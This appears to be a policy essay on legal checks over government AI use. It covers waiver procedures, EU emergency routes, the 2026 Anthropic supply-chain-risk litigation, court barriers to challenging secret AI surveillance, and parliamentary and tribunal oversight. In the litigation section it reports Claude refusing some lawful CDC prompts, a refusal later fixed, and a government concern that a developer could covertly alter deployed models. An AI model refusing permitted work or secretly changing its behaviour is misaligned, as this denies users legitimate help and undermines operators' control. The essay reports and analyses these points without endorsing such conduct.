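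OMB's memorandum for civilian agencies, M-25-21, allows an agency's chief AI officer to waive one or more of the minimum practices for a particular high-impact system, even when there is no emergency. The officer must first assess the system and conclude in writing that following the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations.

Suppose a benefits agency expects a wave of applications after a hurricane and wants software in place beforehand to flag suspicious claims. Its chief AI officer could waive the pre-deployment test on the ground that it would delay payments. The officer would have to report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, track it, and reconsider it if the conditions of use change significantly. The officer could revoke it at any time.

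The Deputy Secretary of Defense, the Pentagon's second-in-command, can waive only the senior review, while a chief AI officer, a less senior official whose job includes promoting AI, can waive the testing itself. However, the public summary of the chief AI officer's waiver would let a claimants' group learn that the benefits agency had skipped a test and complain to a newspaper or a member of Congress, whereas nobody has a similar opportunity with the Navy's drones.

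### Can an outsider stop the use in time?

A check protects people best if someone outside the agency can use it before the harm happens. The procedures do very differently on that test:

| Procedure | Who decides | When an outsider first hears | Can an outsider stop it in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition, ordinary route | Judge or independent authority | Before use | Yes |
| Live facial recognition, urgent route | The police, then a judge or independent authority | Up to 24 hours after the start | Only if the use lasts long enough |
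| Later search for a known suspect | The police, then a judge or administrative authority | Up to 48 hours after the start | Rarely the search, sometimes the use of its results |
| Later search to identify an unknown suspect | The police | When a regulator asks or a case reaches court | No |
| Early use of an unassessed system, ordinary route | Regulator | Before use | Yes |
| Early use of an unassessed system, urgent route | Police or civil protection, then the regulator | During or after use | Only if the use lasts long enough |
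| Pentagon waiver for autonomous weapons | Deputy Secretary of Defense | Up to 30 days after the waiver | No |
| Civilian agency waiver | The agency's chief AI officer | Up to 30 days after the waiver | Possibly, if OMB or public pressure persuades the agency |

The European procedures work better mainly because a refusal takes effect automatically. If a judge refuses to authorize live facial recognition, the police must stop using it. Readers of the American notices learn about a particular waiver but have no power over it, so any check depends on whether Congress or OMB chooses to intervene by other means.

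The urgent European routes could be improved easily. Member states write the detailed rules for live facial recognition and may make them stricter than the Act, so a government could require a duty judge to answer within a few hours. Many countries already have judges on call for urgent warrants. A six-hour deadline covering both the request and the answer would have ended the search at the station on Friday night.

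Giving an outsider a veto over weapons would be much harder. A civilian judge has little basis for deciding whether a fleet urgently needs autonomous drones, and few governments would accept the delay or the risk of a leak. A time limit would be easier to accept. Under Article 46 of the AI Act, early use is lawful only while the missing assessment continues. If the Pentagon's waiver worked the same way, the Navy could send its drones to sea immediately but would have to withdraw them if they later failed the senior review.

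## Government power over AI companies' own limits

Where no law restricts how an army or intelligence agency uses AI, the only limit from outside the government may be the supplier's usage policy, which lists things customers agree not to do with the product. In 2026 the US Department of War set out to remove such limits from its AI contracts, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop two of them. The government then designated Anthropic a security risk under two laws. One federal court set aside the first designation, and another upheld the second.

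### How much a usage policy can stop

In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described three protections for the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to avoid harmful behaviour, separate software monitors for harmful requests and can sometimes intervene, and customers accept the usage policy.

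Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has a weaker second layer. The software gives prompts a risk score but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores or what the department asks the model. An analyst who used Claude Gov to build files on thousands of American protesters would break the contract, but Anthropic would find out only if somebody told it.

A government that dislikes a supplier's limits can buy from someone else. It can also demand that every contract drop the limits, bar the supplier from government work or threaten to compel delivery. The US government tried or threatened all four within two months.

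### The demand for "any lawful use"

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, at first with little conflict. The Department of War cleared Anthropic for top-secret projects after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for defence customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the AI would pick a target and launch the strike itself.

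In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department said that Anthropic must first drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this a general rule, instructing staff in his AI strategy to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services.

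Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control. He also argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. For example, an agency might lawfully hold separate records of where people go, what they buy and whom they call. Combining these records used to take an analyst days per person, but AI could do it for millions of people.

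The Pentagon said it wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans, which its spokesman called illegal in February, nor weapons operating without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The argument was largely about who would decide doubtful cases. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. If that is accurate, a commander would have had good reason to object.

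On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the term. If he refused, the department would label Anthropic a supply chain risk and stop doing business with it, or it might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing private industry in the national defence, to make the company supply Claude without the limits. Using the Act would imply that Claude was too important for the department to lose, which conflicts with the threat to label its supplier a risk.

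Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for agencies that depended on them. Hegseth added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer with military contracts from using Claude for payroll.

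Hegseth signed formal designations on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote that they were "very close here".

### Two laws on supply chain risk

Both laws let the defence secretary exclude a technology supplier from certain work. He must first find in writing that this is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The laws define the risk differently:

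| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously add functions to it or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage an information technology product, maliciously add functions to it, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Warning to the supplier | The law omits the usual advance steps for barring a contractor | Notice and a chance to respond, which the secretary can delay in urgent cases |
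| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in San Francisco | The D.C. Circuit, the only court that may review these exclusions |
| Result | Judge Lin set the designation aside on 27 August 2026 | The court upheld the exclusion by 2–1 on 25 September 2026 |

Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. On 26 March, Judge Lin suspended the measures before her, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the other designation. Its judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the military obtains AI during an armed conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

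### Why Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic

Judge Lin's final judgment covered the section 3252 designation and the two public orders of 27 February. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum by Michael, who warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation.

Anthropic showed that it could not do this, and the government did not dispute the evidence. Once a model is running on the department's systems, Anthropic cannot access it. To change the model, Anthropic must train a new version, which the department tests and approves before use. The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might hide a flaw in a future version. They conceded, however, that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. The only factor specific to Anthropic was that the department no longer trusted it.

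Judge Lin held that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a supply chain risk and that the designation was arbitrary. The record contained no explanation of which less intrusive measures the department had considered. The statute concerns sensitive national security systems, so it also gave Hegseth no power to forbid defence contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Michael's memorandum said that the risk grew when Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Other evidence fitted her conclusion that officials wanted to punish a critic. The department had used Claude under the same limits for two years without calling them a security risk. After the designation, the government discussed using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, for sensitive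 work.

The government had also denied Anthropic due process by blacklisting it without first letting it answer the allegations. Given that chance, Anthropic could have quickly corrected the mistake about its control over deployed models.

The judgment did not oblige anyone to buy Claude, because both sides accepted that the department may choose its own suppliers.

### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the department

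Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), joined by Judge Neomi Rao. Because section 4713 covers "any person", the majority did not need to find that Anthropic was an enemy. It also gave the statute's verbs broad dictionary meanings. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, the majority took "manipulate" to mean arrange, operate or control skilfully, and "deny" to mean decline to allow.

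Under those definitions, the department could make its case fairly easily. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and they had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In 2025, for example, the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Katsas as saying that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," though he accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions.

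The majority also responded to the evidence that Anthropic cannot alter a deployed model. It reasoned that the department needs new versions and that Anthropic shapes each of them through training. Judge Lin had asked mainly what the company could do to the version of Claude already in use, while Katsas was equally concerned with the next version.

The judges also interpreted one incident differently. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in an overseas operation, reportedly the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. In Katsas's view, the episode left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Judge Lin noted that Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use. One executive's question is weak evidence that a company would sabotage a military operation, though it could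 reasonably make a commander want clearer terms.

On free speech, the majority found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because it campaigned for AI regulation. The timing gives this some support, because Hegseth threatened the designation two days before Amodei's public refusal and tied the threat to the term. However, newspapers had already been covering the dispute for weeks, and Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's public statements among its reasons. Judge Lin also cited a government filing that described a risk of hidden changes to Claude regardless of the contract's terms. If that risk was the department's real concern, Anthropic could not have resolved it by signing.

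### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson would have ruled for Anthropic. Because "manipulate" is a general word at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", she read it to cover only acts that are intentionally subversive and deceptive. She concluded that the law did not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

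Her reading seems better, although the majority can point to a real difference between the two laws. Congress wrote "adversary" in section 3252 and "any person" in section 4713, so the later law must reach further. But it could do so by covering a corrupt employee at a loyal American company, who can commit sabotage without being a foreign adversary. The phrase "any person" covers who can create the risk, but doesn't settle whether openly declared limits count as manipulation.

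The majority's definition is also broad enough to cover every major developer, since each trains its models to refuse some requests and so controls its product in a way that denies a function. The others avoid the same treatment mostly because the secretary has chosen not to designate them. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, added that the panel relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own statements indicated that it had other threats in mind.

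### The urgent route

Section 4713 has its own emergency exemption. The secretary can postpone giving the supplier notice and a chance to respond if an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, but must then provide both as soon as practicable.

Hegseth used this route. The exclusion took effect at once, and Anthropic learnt of it by email on 4 March. The department sent its supporting material on 19 March, and Anthropic replied. On 3 June, Hegseth refused to reverse his decision.

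Anthropic argued that nothing had been urgent. In April the judges considered the meaning of an urgent security interest a novel and difficult question, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. In September they left that question open. The majority held that any error was harmless, because Anthropic had since put its case to the department and lost, and that the need for speed made a later hearing enough to satisfy the Constitution. Judge Lin, who reviewed the same events under the other statute, had found no urgency that justified skipping a hearing beforehand.

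The claim of urgency is hard to accept because the department gave its staff up to 180 days to remove Claude from its systems. It could reasonably have wanted to stop new purchases immediately while it replaced existing software, but it is difficult to see why it could not have waited two weeks for Anthropic's answer.

The harmless-error ruling gives future secretaries little reason to hear objections before they act. A secretary can claim urgency, hear the objection afterwards, reject it himself and then use that rejection to excuse the missing hearing. European police who start live facial recognition without permission must at least get approval from a judge or another independent authority. Anthropic did not get a court ruling on its exclusion until almost seven months after Hegseth signed it.

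### What happens while the appeals continue

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast. The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse was writing.

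For now the upheld designation keeps Claude out of the department's supply chain. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported in April that the designation bars contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts. Judge Lin's judgment lifted the wider bans, so other agencies can use Claude and defence contractors can use it for unrelated work. The government's appeal against her earlier order was on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled, and further appeals in both cases could take years.

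### The terms that other suppliers work under

OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal on 27 February, within hours of the break with Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer". Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked, though he was not a neutral judge of a competitor's contract. A technical layer could in principle protect people better than a usage policy, because it works even when the supplier cannot see what the customer is doing.

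However, a layer like that may be legally vulnerable. If the software blocked a lawful request, its maker would be deliberately denying a function, which is how the majority defined the risk. The protection would then depend on the department continuing to tolerate it.

Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised Anthropic's concerns. His January instruction applies to every contract for AI services, so a company that wants the work has to accept "any lawful use" or persuade the department to make an exception. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities.

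In June the White House extended the policy beyond the Pentagon with a memorandum, NSPM-11, that bans suppliers to any of the security agencies from disabling or materially changing a system without approval. Companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum lose their contracts. Exceptions are possible but last only one year.

The ban on switching systems off is reasonable, since troops should not lose a tool during an operation because of a business dispute. It would change little for Anthropic, because the company already has no access to deployed models. The rule requiring approval for changes needs more care. If a supplier discovers that its model mistakes ambulances for military trucks, a slow approval would leave the dangerous version in use.

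An exception may be what preserves a supplier's safeguard. Because exceptions are limited to one year, that safeguard is lost unless an official renews the exception. Expiry dates normally have the opposite effect, restoring a safeguard that was suspended.

### Who should decide what the military may do with AI

The government's argument is about democratic control. Voters elect the president and Congress but not Anthropic's board, and armies do not usually let a missile manufacturer choose their targets. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the department, makes a moderate version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He says a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but a supplier of critical AI creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses.

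Anthropic made a technical argument and a moral one. The technical argument was that the developer knows best where its model fails. Similarly, an engine manufacturer can state the temperature above which its engine is unsafe without trying to command the air force. Amodei defended his limits this way, writing that they came from understanding "how these particular models behave". This argument suits autonomous weapons, but it should weaken as models become more reliable.

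The surveillance limit is different because better models make mass surveillance easier. In setting it, the company was mostly making a moral judgment about how a democracy should treat its citizens, on which it has no special expertise. Like any business, it can still refuse to take part.

The democratic argument would be stronger if legislators had decided what counts as lawful. Many AI laws exclude defence, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons allows such weapons after a senior review. The department can also rewrite that directive. "Any lawful use" therefore leaves many decisions to the executive branch, including some that Congress has never debated. Relying on companies is no better a permanent solution. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions during the negotiations, and a supplier with weaker finances might have dropped them all.

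The two sides agreed on more than their public statements suggested. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, and the government was free to accept. A buyer that changes suppliers gets full control over its own systems, and the company keeps its principles. The designation also penalised the company, which is much harder to justify on grounds of democratic control.

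### When security powers add safeguards

Governments can also use national security powers to impose safeguards that no legislature has enacted. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, the law that Hegseth later threatened to use against Anthropic's limits. The order required developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans, protections against theft of the finished models, and safety test results. Congress had passed no law requiring such reports, so the requirement ended with the order in January 2025.

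Trump's Executive Order 14409 relies on voluntary testing instead. This can still be useful, since government specialists may know things about weapons or enemy hacking methods that a company's own testers don't. But a developer in a hurry can decline the tests, and the least careful developers are probably the most likely to.

In June 2026 the government used a much stronger tool. It sent a letter about export licences that led to two AI models being offline for 18 days. Export law gives officials power over what American companies supply to foreigners. A licence requirement can also affect American customers, because a company that cannot reliably tell them from foreign users may have to withdraw a model from everyone.

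An episode like this shows that the government can stop a model within days if it thinks the model is dangerous. Few AI laws allow this, and legislators would need months to write a comparable rule. Publishing the reasons for stopping a model could be harmful, because a description of how it helps someone build a weapon might help others build one.

The government has not published the framework that followed the letter. Keeping the criteria secret is harder to defend than keeping a particular danger secret, because developers outside the discussions cannot design their models to meet criteria they have never seen. A hospital that depends on a model cannot judge how likely another interruption is. When a model comes back online, the public cannot tell whether its maker fixed a fault or the officials changed their minds.

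Discretion also makes unfair treatment hard to detect. Suppose two companies release equally capable models, and officials send a letter only to the one that has criticised the president. If the criteria were published, that company could show that its rival also met them. Otherwise it would have to prove the officials' motive, as Anthropic tried to do in two courts with different results. It might not get the chance, because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual court review of agency action.

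A company whose main product is offline also has reason to give way quietly. It loses income every day and will probably accept conditions it would otherwise contest, including conditions that have little to do with safety. Anthropic, by contrast, could keep selling to other customers while it fought over one group.

The government could fix much of this without revealing anything dangerous. It could publish the capabilities that trigger a letter, set a deadline for each review and give the full reasons to the relevant committees of Congress in secret. Section 4713 already requires a written finding and lets a supplier go to court. Anthropic did not win its case, but because of those protections the department had to state its reasons, and the full court can now consider a judge's dissent.

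## What courts still review

Anthropic could go to court because the law required the government to tell the company that it had been excluded. People harmed by an exempt AI system rarely get such a notice. For example, an intelligence agency's software might classify a Chicago translator as a terrorist because of the pattern of her trips and her frequent calls to clients in Syria, and put her on a watchlist. Border officers might then search her laptop whenever she flies home, and a defence contractor might withdraw a job offer without explanation. Before a judge would rule on whether this was lawful, she would have to find out that the software exists, show that it harmed her, overcome the government's claims of secrecy and persuade the judge to question a security decision.

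### Finding out

People often learn about secret surveillance by accident. James Malone, an English antiques dealer, discovered by chance in 1977 that the police were tapping his telephone, according to Computer Weekly's *The Investigatory Powers Tribunal explained*. Ahmad Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist who had interviewed Osama bin Laden, said he found his name in SKYNET, a leaked American intelligence document. The document identified potential terrorists from metadata, such as patterns of communication and travel.

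Criminal defendants are somewhat better placed, because American prosecutors must tell them if evidence comes from certain kinds of foreign intelligence surveillance. The translator has not been charged with anything, so would not get this notice. Even a defendant who does get it may not learn that software first picked them out.

### Showing an injury

American federal courts hear a case only if the person suing has standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a ruling could remedy. The leading case on secret surveillance is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups had challenged Section 702, a law that lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without showing probable cause for each target. They often spoke to people who were likely targets. The Court ruled against them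 by 5–4 because their injury was not "certainly impending". In its view, they were guessing at five things:

1. The government would target their foreign contacts.
2. It would use Section 702 and not some other power.
3. The special court that supervises foreign intelligence surveillance would approve.
4. The interception would succeed.
5. Their own conversations would be among those intercepted.

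Some of the plaintiffs had spent money to avoid surveillance, for instance by travelling to meet people in person. That did not give them standing either, since otherwise anyone could acquire it "for the price of a plane ticket".

If the agency used an AI system, the translator would also have to show that it ran her calls through the software and that the result led to the searches. Zaidan's case failed at a similar point. He believed that the SKYNET listing had put him on the "Kill List" of people whom the United States may target with lethal force. In *Zaidan v. Trump* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia accepted for the sake of argument that SKYNET had flagged him, but saw nothing to suggest that people it flagged ended up on the Kill List. Zaidan had not challenged the SKYNET listing itself, so the court did not decide whether being falsely flagged is itself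 an injury.

Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist who sued with him, survived five air attacks in Syria within three months in 2016, including at least one in which a drone fired a Hellfire missile. The judge let three of his claims proceed, but the D.C. Circuit dismissed the case for lack of standing. Judge Karen Henderson found no facts establishing that the missiles were American or that anyone had aimed them at Kareem, Klehm (2021) reports in *D.C. Circuit Dismisses "Kill List" Case for Lack of Standing*. The Supreme Court then declined to hear the case without giving a reason, according to Reprieve's *US Supreme Court rejects journalist Bilal Abdul Kareem's 'kill list' lawsuit*.

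Standing rules reasonably stop judges from supervising the government whenever somebody dislikes a policy, but when applied to secret programmes, they protect an agency better the more it hides. The translator has a stronger case for standing than the *Clapper* plaintiffs because officers have already searched her laptop. People can also sue over a watchlist once it visibly affects them. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man continue his case about the No Fly List even though the government had taken him off it.

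### Getting past secrecy

Even if the translator has standing, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explained the procedure in *Kareem v. Haspel* in 2019, before the appeal court ruled on Kareem's standing. First, the head of the responsible department must personally consider the matter and formally claim the privilege. The judge then decides whether disclosure poses a reasonable danger, often without looking at the secret evidence. If it does, the judge decides whether the case can continue without that evidence.

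Kareem's lawsuit could not continue without the privileged information. The judge called his need for it "unquestionably strong", but no need outweighs the privilege once a court accepts it. Kareem asked for the procedure used in criminal trials, where the government may have to give the defence a summary of secret evidence. The judge replied that prosecutors can protect a secret by dropping the case, which the government cannot do when someone else has brought it. Officials had offered to read a written statement from Kareem, but he wanted to see their information first so that he could rebut it. Someone flagged by an algorithm would have the same difficulty, because it is hard to correct a score without knowing what went into it.

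Two Supreme Court rulings from March 2022 made the privilege harder to overcome. In *United States v. Zubaydah*, a Guantánamo prisoner wanted two former CIA contractors to give evidence about a secret prison in Poland that journalists and the European Court of Human Rights had already described. The Supreme Court held that the contractors' evidence would still amount to official confirmation, which could damage the trust of foreign intelligence services. By the same logic, the agency would not have to admit using the watchlist software just because the press had reported on it.

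*FBI v. Fazaga* concerned three Muslim men in California who said the FBI had spied on them because of their religion. A surveillance statute allows judges to examine certain secret material in private, and the men argued that this procedure replaced the state secrets privilege. The Court unanimously disagreed, but sent the case back without deciding whether the privilege required dismissal. The translator therefore could not rely on that procedure to get the software's records before a judge. She might still win if she could prove her case with other evidence, such as the border officers' testimony.

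The privilege is easier to justify for details that would help someone evade detection than for a plain fact such as whether anyone tested the software before use. A judge could in principle separate the two, but not if even the software's existence is secret, as an agency may argue.

### Questioning a security judgment

Judges who do rule on the substance of a case often defer to the government. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to uphold a presidential order restricting entry from several countries, most of them with Muslim majorities. As a candidate, Donald Trump had called for a ban on Muslims entering the country. The majority considered his statements but asked only whether the order could reasonably rest on a security purpose unrelated to religious hostility. The majority found that the order could, partly because it did not mention religion and followed a review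 by several agencies.

A government defending AI that screens visa applicants would make the same points. A risk score looks neutral even if the software was trained on years of biased decisions. But *Hawaii* concerned foreigners seeking entry, over whom the president has unusually wide power. An American citizen like the translator could ask for closer scrutiny. The two Anthropic rulings show that the outcome can depend heavily on whether a judge tests the government's reasons against the evidence.

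Some judges would dismiss a case about a targeting tool before weighing the government's reasons for using it. In 2010 the father of Anwar al-Aulaqi, an American in Yemen, sued to stop the US government from killing his son. Judge John Bates asked why officials need a court's approval to put a citizen abroad under electronic surveillance but claim that no court may examine a decision to kill him. But he dismissed the case, concluding that such a decision can be "judicially unreviewable". A drone strike killed al-Aulaqi the following year. If judges will not review a decision by senior officials to kill a named citizen, they are unlikely to review the software that suggested a target.

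### How Strasbourg reviews secret surveillance

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints against Council of Europe states, usually after national courts have dealt with them. On 25 May 2021 it decided two cases on bulk interception, *Big Brother Watch* against Britain and *Centrum för Rättvisa* against Sweden. In bulk interception, an agency collects huge numbers of communications and then searches them.

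The applicants did not have to prove that anyone had watched them. In the Swedish case, the Court first asked whether the law could affect the applicant, as a law covering all users of communication services does. It then asked whether the country offered an effective way to complain. The Court will examine the law itself if there is none, but otherwise applicants must show that their situation puts them at risk of being watched. Secrecy therefore helps applicants under this test, whereas it helped the government in *Clapper*.

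The Court accepted that states may intercept in bulk, but required "end-to-end safeguards". An independent body must authorise the operation at the outset, the agency must assess at each stage whether its actions are necessary and proportionate, and the operation must be subject to independent supervision and later review. The Court also listed eight matters that it examines together. It had search terms and human analysts in mind, so the right-hand column below is an inference about AI.

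| What the Court examines | What this would probably require of AI analysis |
|---|---|
| The grounds for interception | A law that states the purposes for which the agency may analyse the data |
| When the agency may intercept someone's communications | Limits on whose data goes into the model |
| How authorisation works | An independent body that knows what kinds of pattern the model looks for |
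| How staff select, examine and use material | Rules on which scores justify a closer look, with a record of each search |
| Precautions when sharing material | Conditions for passing a list of flagged people to an ally |
| Time limits and deletion | Deletion of old scores as well as the underlying messages |
| Independent supervision | Inspectors who can examine the model and have faults corrected |
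| Independent review afterwards | A body that can hear a complaint and order a remedy |

Britain and Sweden both lost. In Britain, a minister rather than an independent body authorised interception, warrant applications did not identify the categories of search terms, and analysts needed no prior internal approval to use terms linked to a particular person. In Sweden, a court approved operations in advance, but the country lacked a clear rule on destroying some material, did not require officials to consider privacy before sharing intelligence abroad, and offered no effective review afterwards.

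AI makes one part of the test hard to apply. The Court reasoned that the intrusion grows as an agency moves from collecting data to studying a particular person, and that safeguards must grow with it. But a model can assess everyone at the first stage, before a human has read anything. An agency would call this filtering, while a claimant would say the agency has already studied millions of people. The claimant has the better argument when the model produces a score for each person, because officials can act on a score without reading a single message. The Court also refused to treat metadata as automatically less sensitive than content, which matters for tools like SKYNET.

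Judge Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque agreed that Britain had broken the Convention but thought the Court should not have accepted this kind of bulk interception at all. The first applicants complained in 2013, and the process was so slow that Britain had replaced the law by the time they won.

### What a declared emergency changes

Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows a state to depart from some of its duties in wartime or another emergency "threatening the life of the nation". Under its text, each measure must go no further than the situation strictly requires and must respect the state's other duties under international law. The government must also tell the Council of Europe's secretary general which measures it has taken and why, and report when they end.

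No emergency permits torture, slavery or punishment for something that was not a crime at the time. The right to life also remains in force, except for deaths from lawful acts of war. If a targeting system killed civilians, the question would therefore be whether the attack was lawful under the law of armed conflict. Privacy does not have the same protection, so a government under attack could suspend some of the safeguards on AI analysis of phone traffic, but it could not use the analysis to choose prisoners for torture.

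The Court usually accepts a government's claim that an emergency exists but examines the measures more closely. After the attacks of September 2001, Britain used Article 15 to detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. In *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the Court agreed that an emergency existed but found the detentions disproportionate because they singled out foreigners when some British citizens posed a similar threat. An emergency AI system that screened only foreigners could fail for the same reason. Article 15 sets no maximum duration, but a government that relies on it must declare what it is doing. A government can use the EU AI Act's exclusion without such a declaration.

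### A court built for secret cases

In *Clapper*, someone suggested at the hearing that the government could tell a judge privately whether it was watching the plaintiffs. The U.S. Supreme Court called this "puzzling", because a terrorist could then file a lawsuit and learn from the result whether he was under surveillance. Since 2000, the United Kingdom has had a court that works in roughly this way, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about covert surveillance by public bodies and about the conduct of the intelligence services. The tribunal's *Possible complaint outcomes* explains that it gives the same answer, "no determination", to people nobody watched and to people an agency watched lawfully, so that the answer doesn't reveal who was under surveillance.

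A complaint to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal is free and does not necessarily need evidence. Singh (2025), a judge who had just finished seven years as the tribunal's president, describes its powers in the lecture *The Investigatory Powers Tribunal*. The agencies must hand over the documents that the tribunal requires, and it can have inspectors visit them unannounced. When it sits without the complainant, it can appoint a lawyer to cross-examine witnesses and argue for more disclosure. It can also get technical advice, which would help in a case about software.

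The tribunal can rule on the law in public without making an agency admit anything. It assumes that the complainant's account is true, decides whether such conduct would be lawful, and then investigates the facts in secret. A British translator could find out this way whether an agency may lawfully use AI to score her calls, even if she never learnt whether one had done so. People outside the UK can also complain if British agencies may have had them under surveillance.

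The tribunal found for complainants in about 5% of the cases it decided between 2012 and 2016, about 1% in 2018 and 2019, and none in 2020. These figures make it look harsher than it is, because it dismisses most complaints as frivolous or vexatious, and a free service that requires no proof will attract many unfounded ones. In 2019, 14% of cases ended in "no determination", and about one in fifteen of the complaints that were not rejected at an earlier stage succeeded. That is still low, and outsiders cannot tell whether this is because the agencies acted lawfully or because the tribunal is cautious.

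People who win at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal can get compensation or have an agency's data about them destroyed. But the tribunal depends on agencies to be candid. The lawyer for two journalists said that police in Northern Ireland disclosed surveillance operations only the night before a hearing in their case, according to Computer Weekly's *Investigatory Powers Tribunal has no power to award costs against PSNI*. The tribunal ruled in December 2024 that police had put the journalists under unlawful surveillance, but it had no power to make the force pay their legal costs. It also cannot hear ordinary negligence claims, so someone harmed by a badly tested system would need to show a breach of human rights or public law.

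### Faults that have not hurt anyone yet

Courts can deal with violations of rights, such as an unlawful search or surveillance without a proper legal basis, usually afterwards. They can seldom deal with an unreliable system before it fails. Suppose an army's drone software recognises military trucks well in summer but mistakes snow-covered school buses for them. A test in January would reveal the fault. Before the first strike, however, nobody can show an American court that they are about to be harmed, and the manufacturer's engineers, who might suspect the problem, have suffered no injury.

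The European Court of Human Rights comes closest to reviewing a danger in advance, because it can rule against a surveillance law without proof that the state has watched the applicant. But it examines the legal safeguards around a system, not how often the system is wrong. A family who lost a child on the bus might eventually win a case, and the judgment might make the army more careful.

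## What legislatures, inspectors and testers still check

Courts rarely deal with a faulty AI system before it hurts someone. Earlier checks fall to bodies that can examine secret programmes, which in the United States are mainly congressional committees, inspectors general, a privacy board and the Pentagon's weapons testers. President Trump's June memorandum on AI in the security agencies called for "rigorous oversight" of new systems but, as Small Wars Journal noted, did not specify who would conduct it.

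### What the Pentagon has to tell Congress

Congress has the strongest powers of these bodies. It can ban a system, refuse to fund it and compel officials to testify. But its committees get most of their information from the Pentagon, so their oversight depends heavily on the reports that the law requires.

Most of those duties come from the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, counted nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act for fiscal year 2026. One of them, section 1061, requires the Pentagon to report waivers for autonomous weapons. Basumallik and colleagues found that the Pentagon need not tell Congress if it later extends a waiver, so a six-month waiver could run for years without a second notice.

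Another provision, section 1533, requires a Pentagon team to write, by June 2027, a standard method for assessing the department's AI models, and to assess all its major systems by January 2028. The team must brief the defence committees within 30 days of each main milestone, which gives them regular chances to ask questions. But a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, so an office assistant with 50,000 users would be assessed but a targeting tool with 40 users might not be. Counting users is a poor way to find the most dangerous systems, as Basumallik and colleagues also pointed out.

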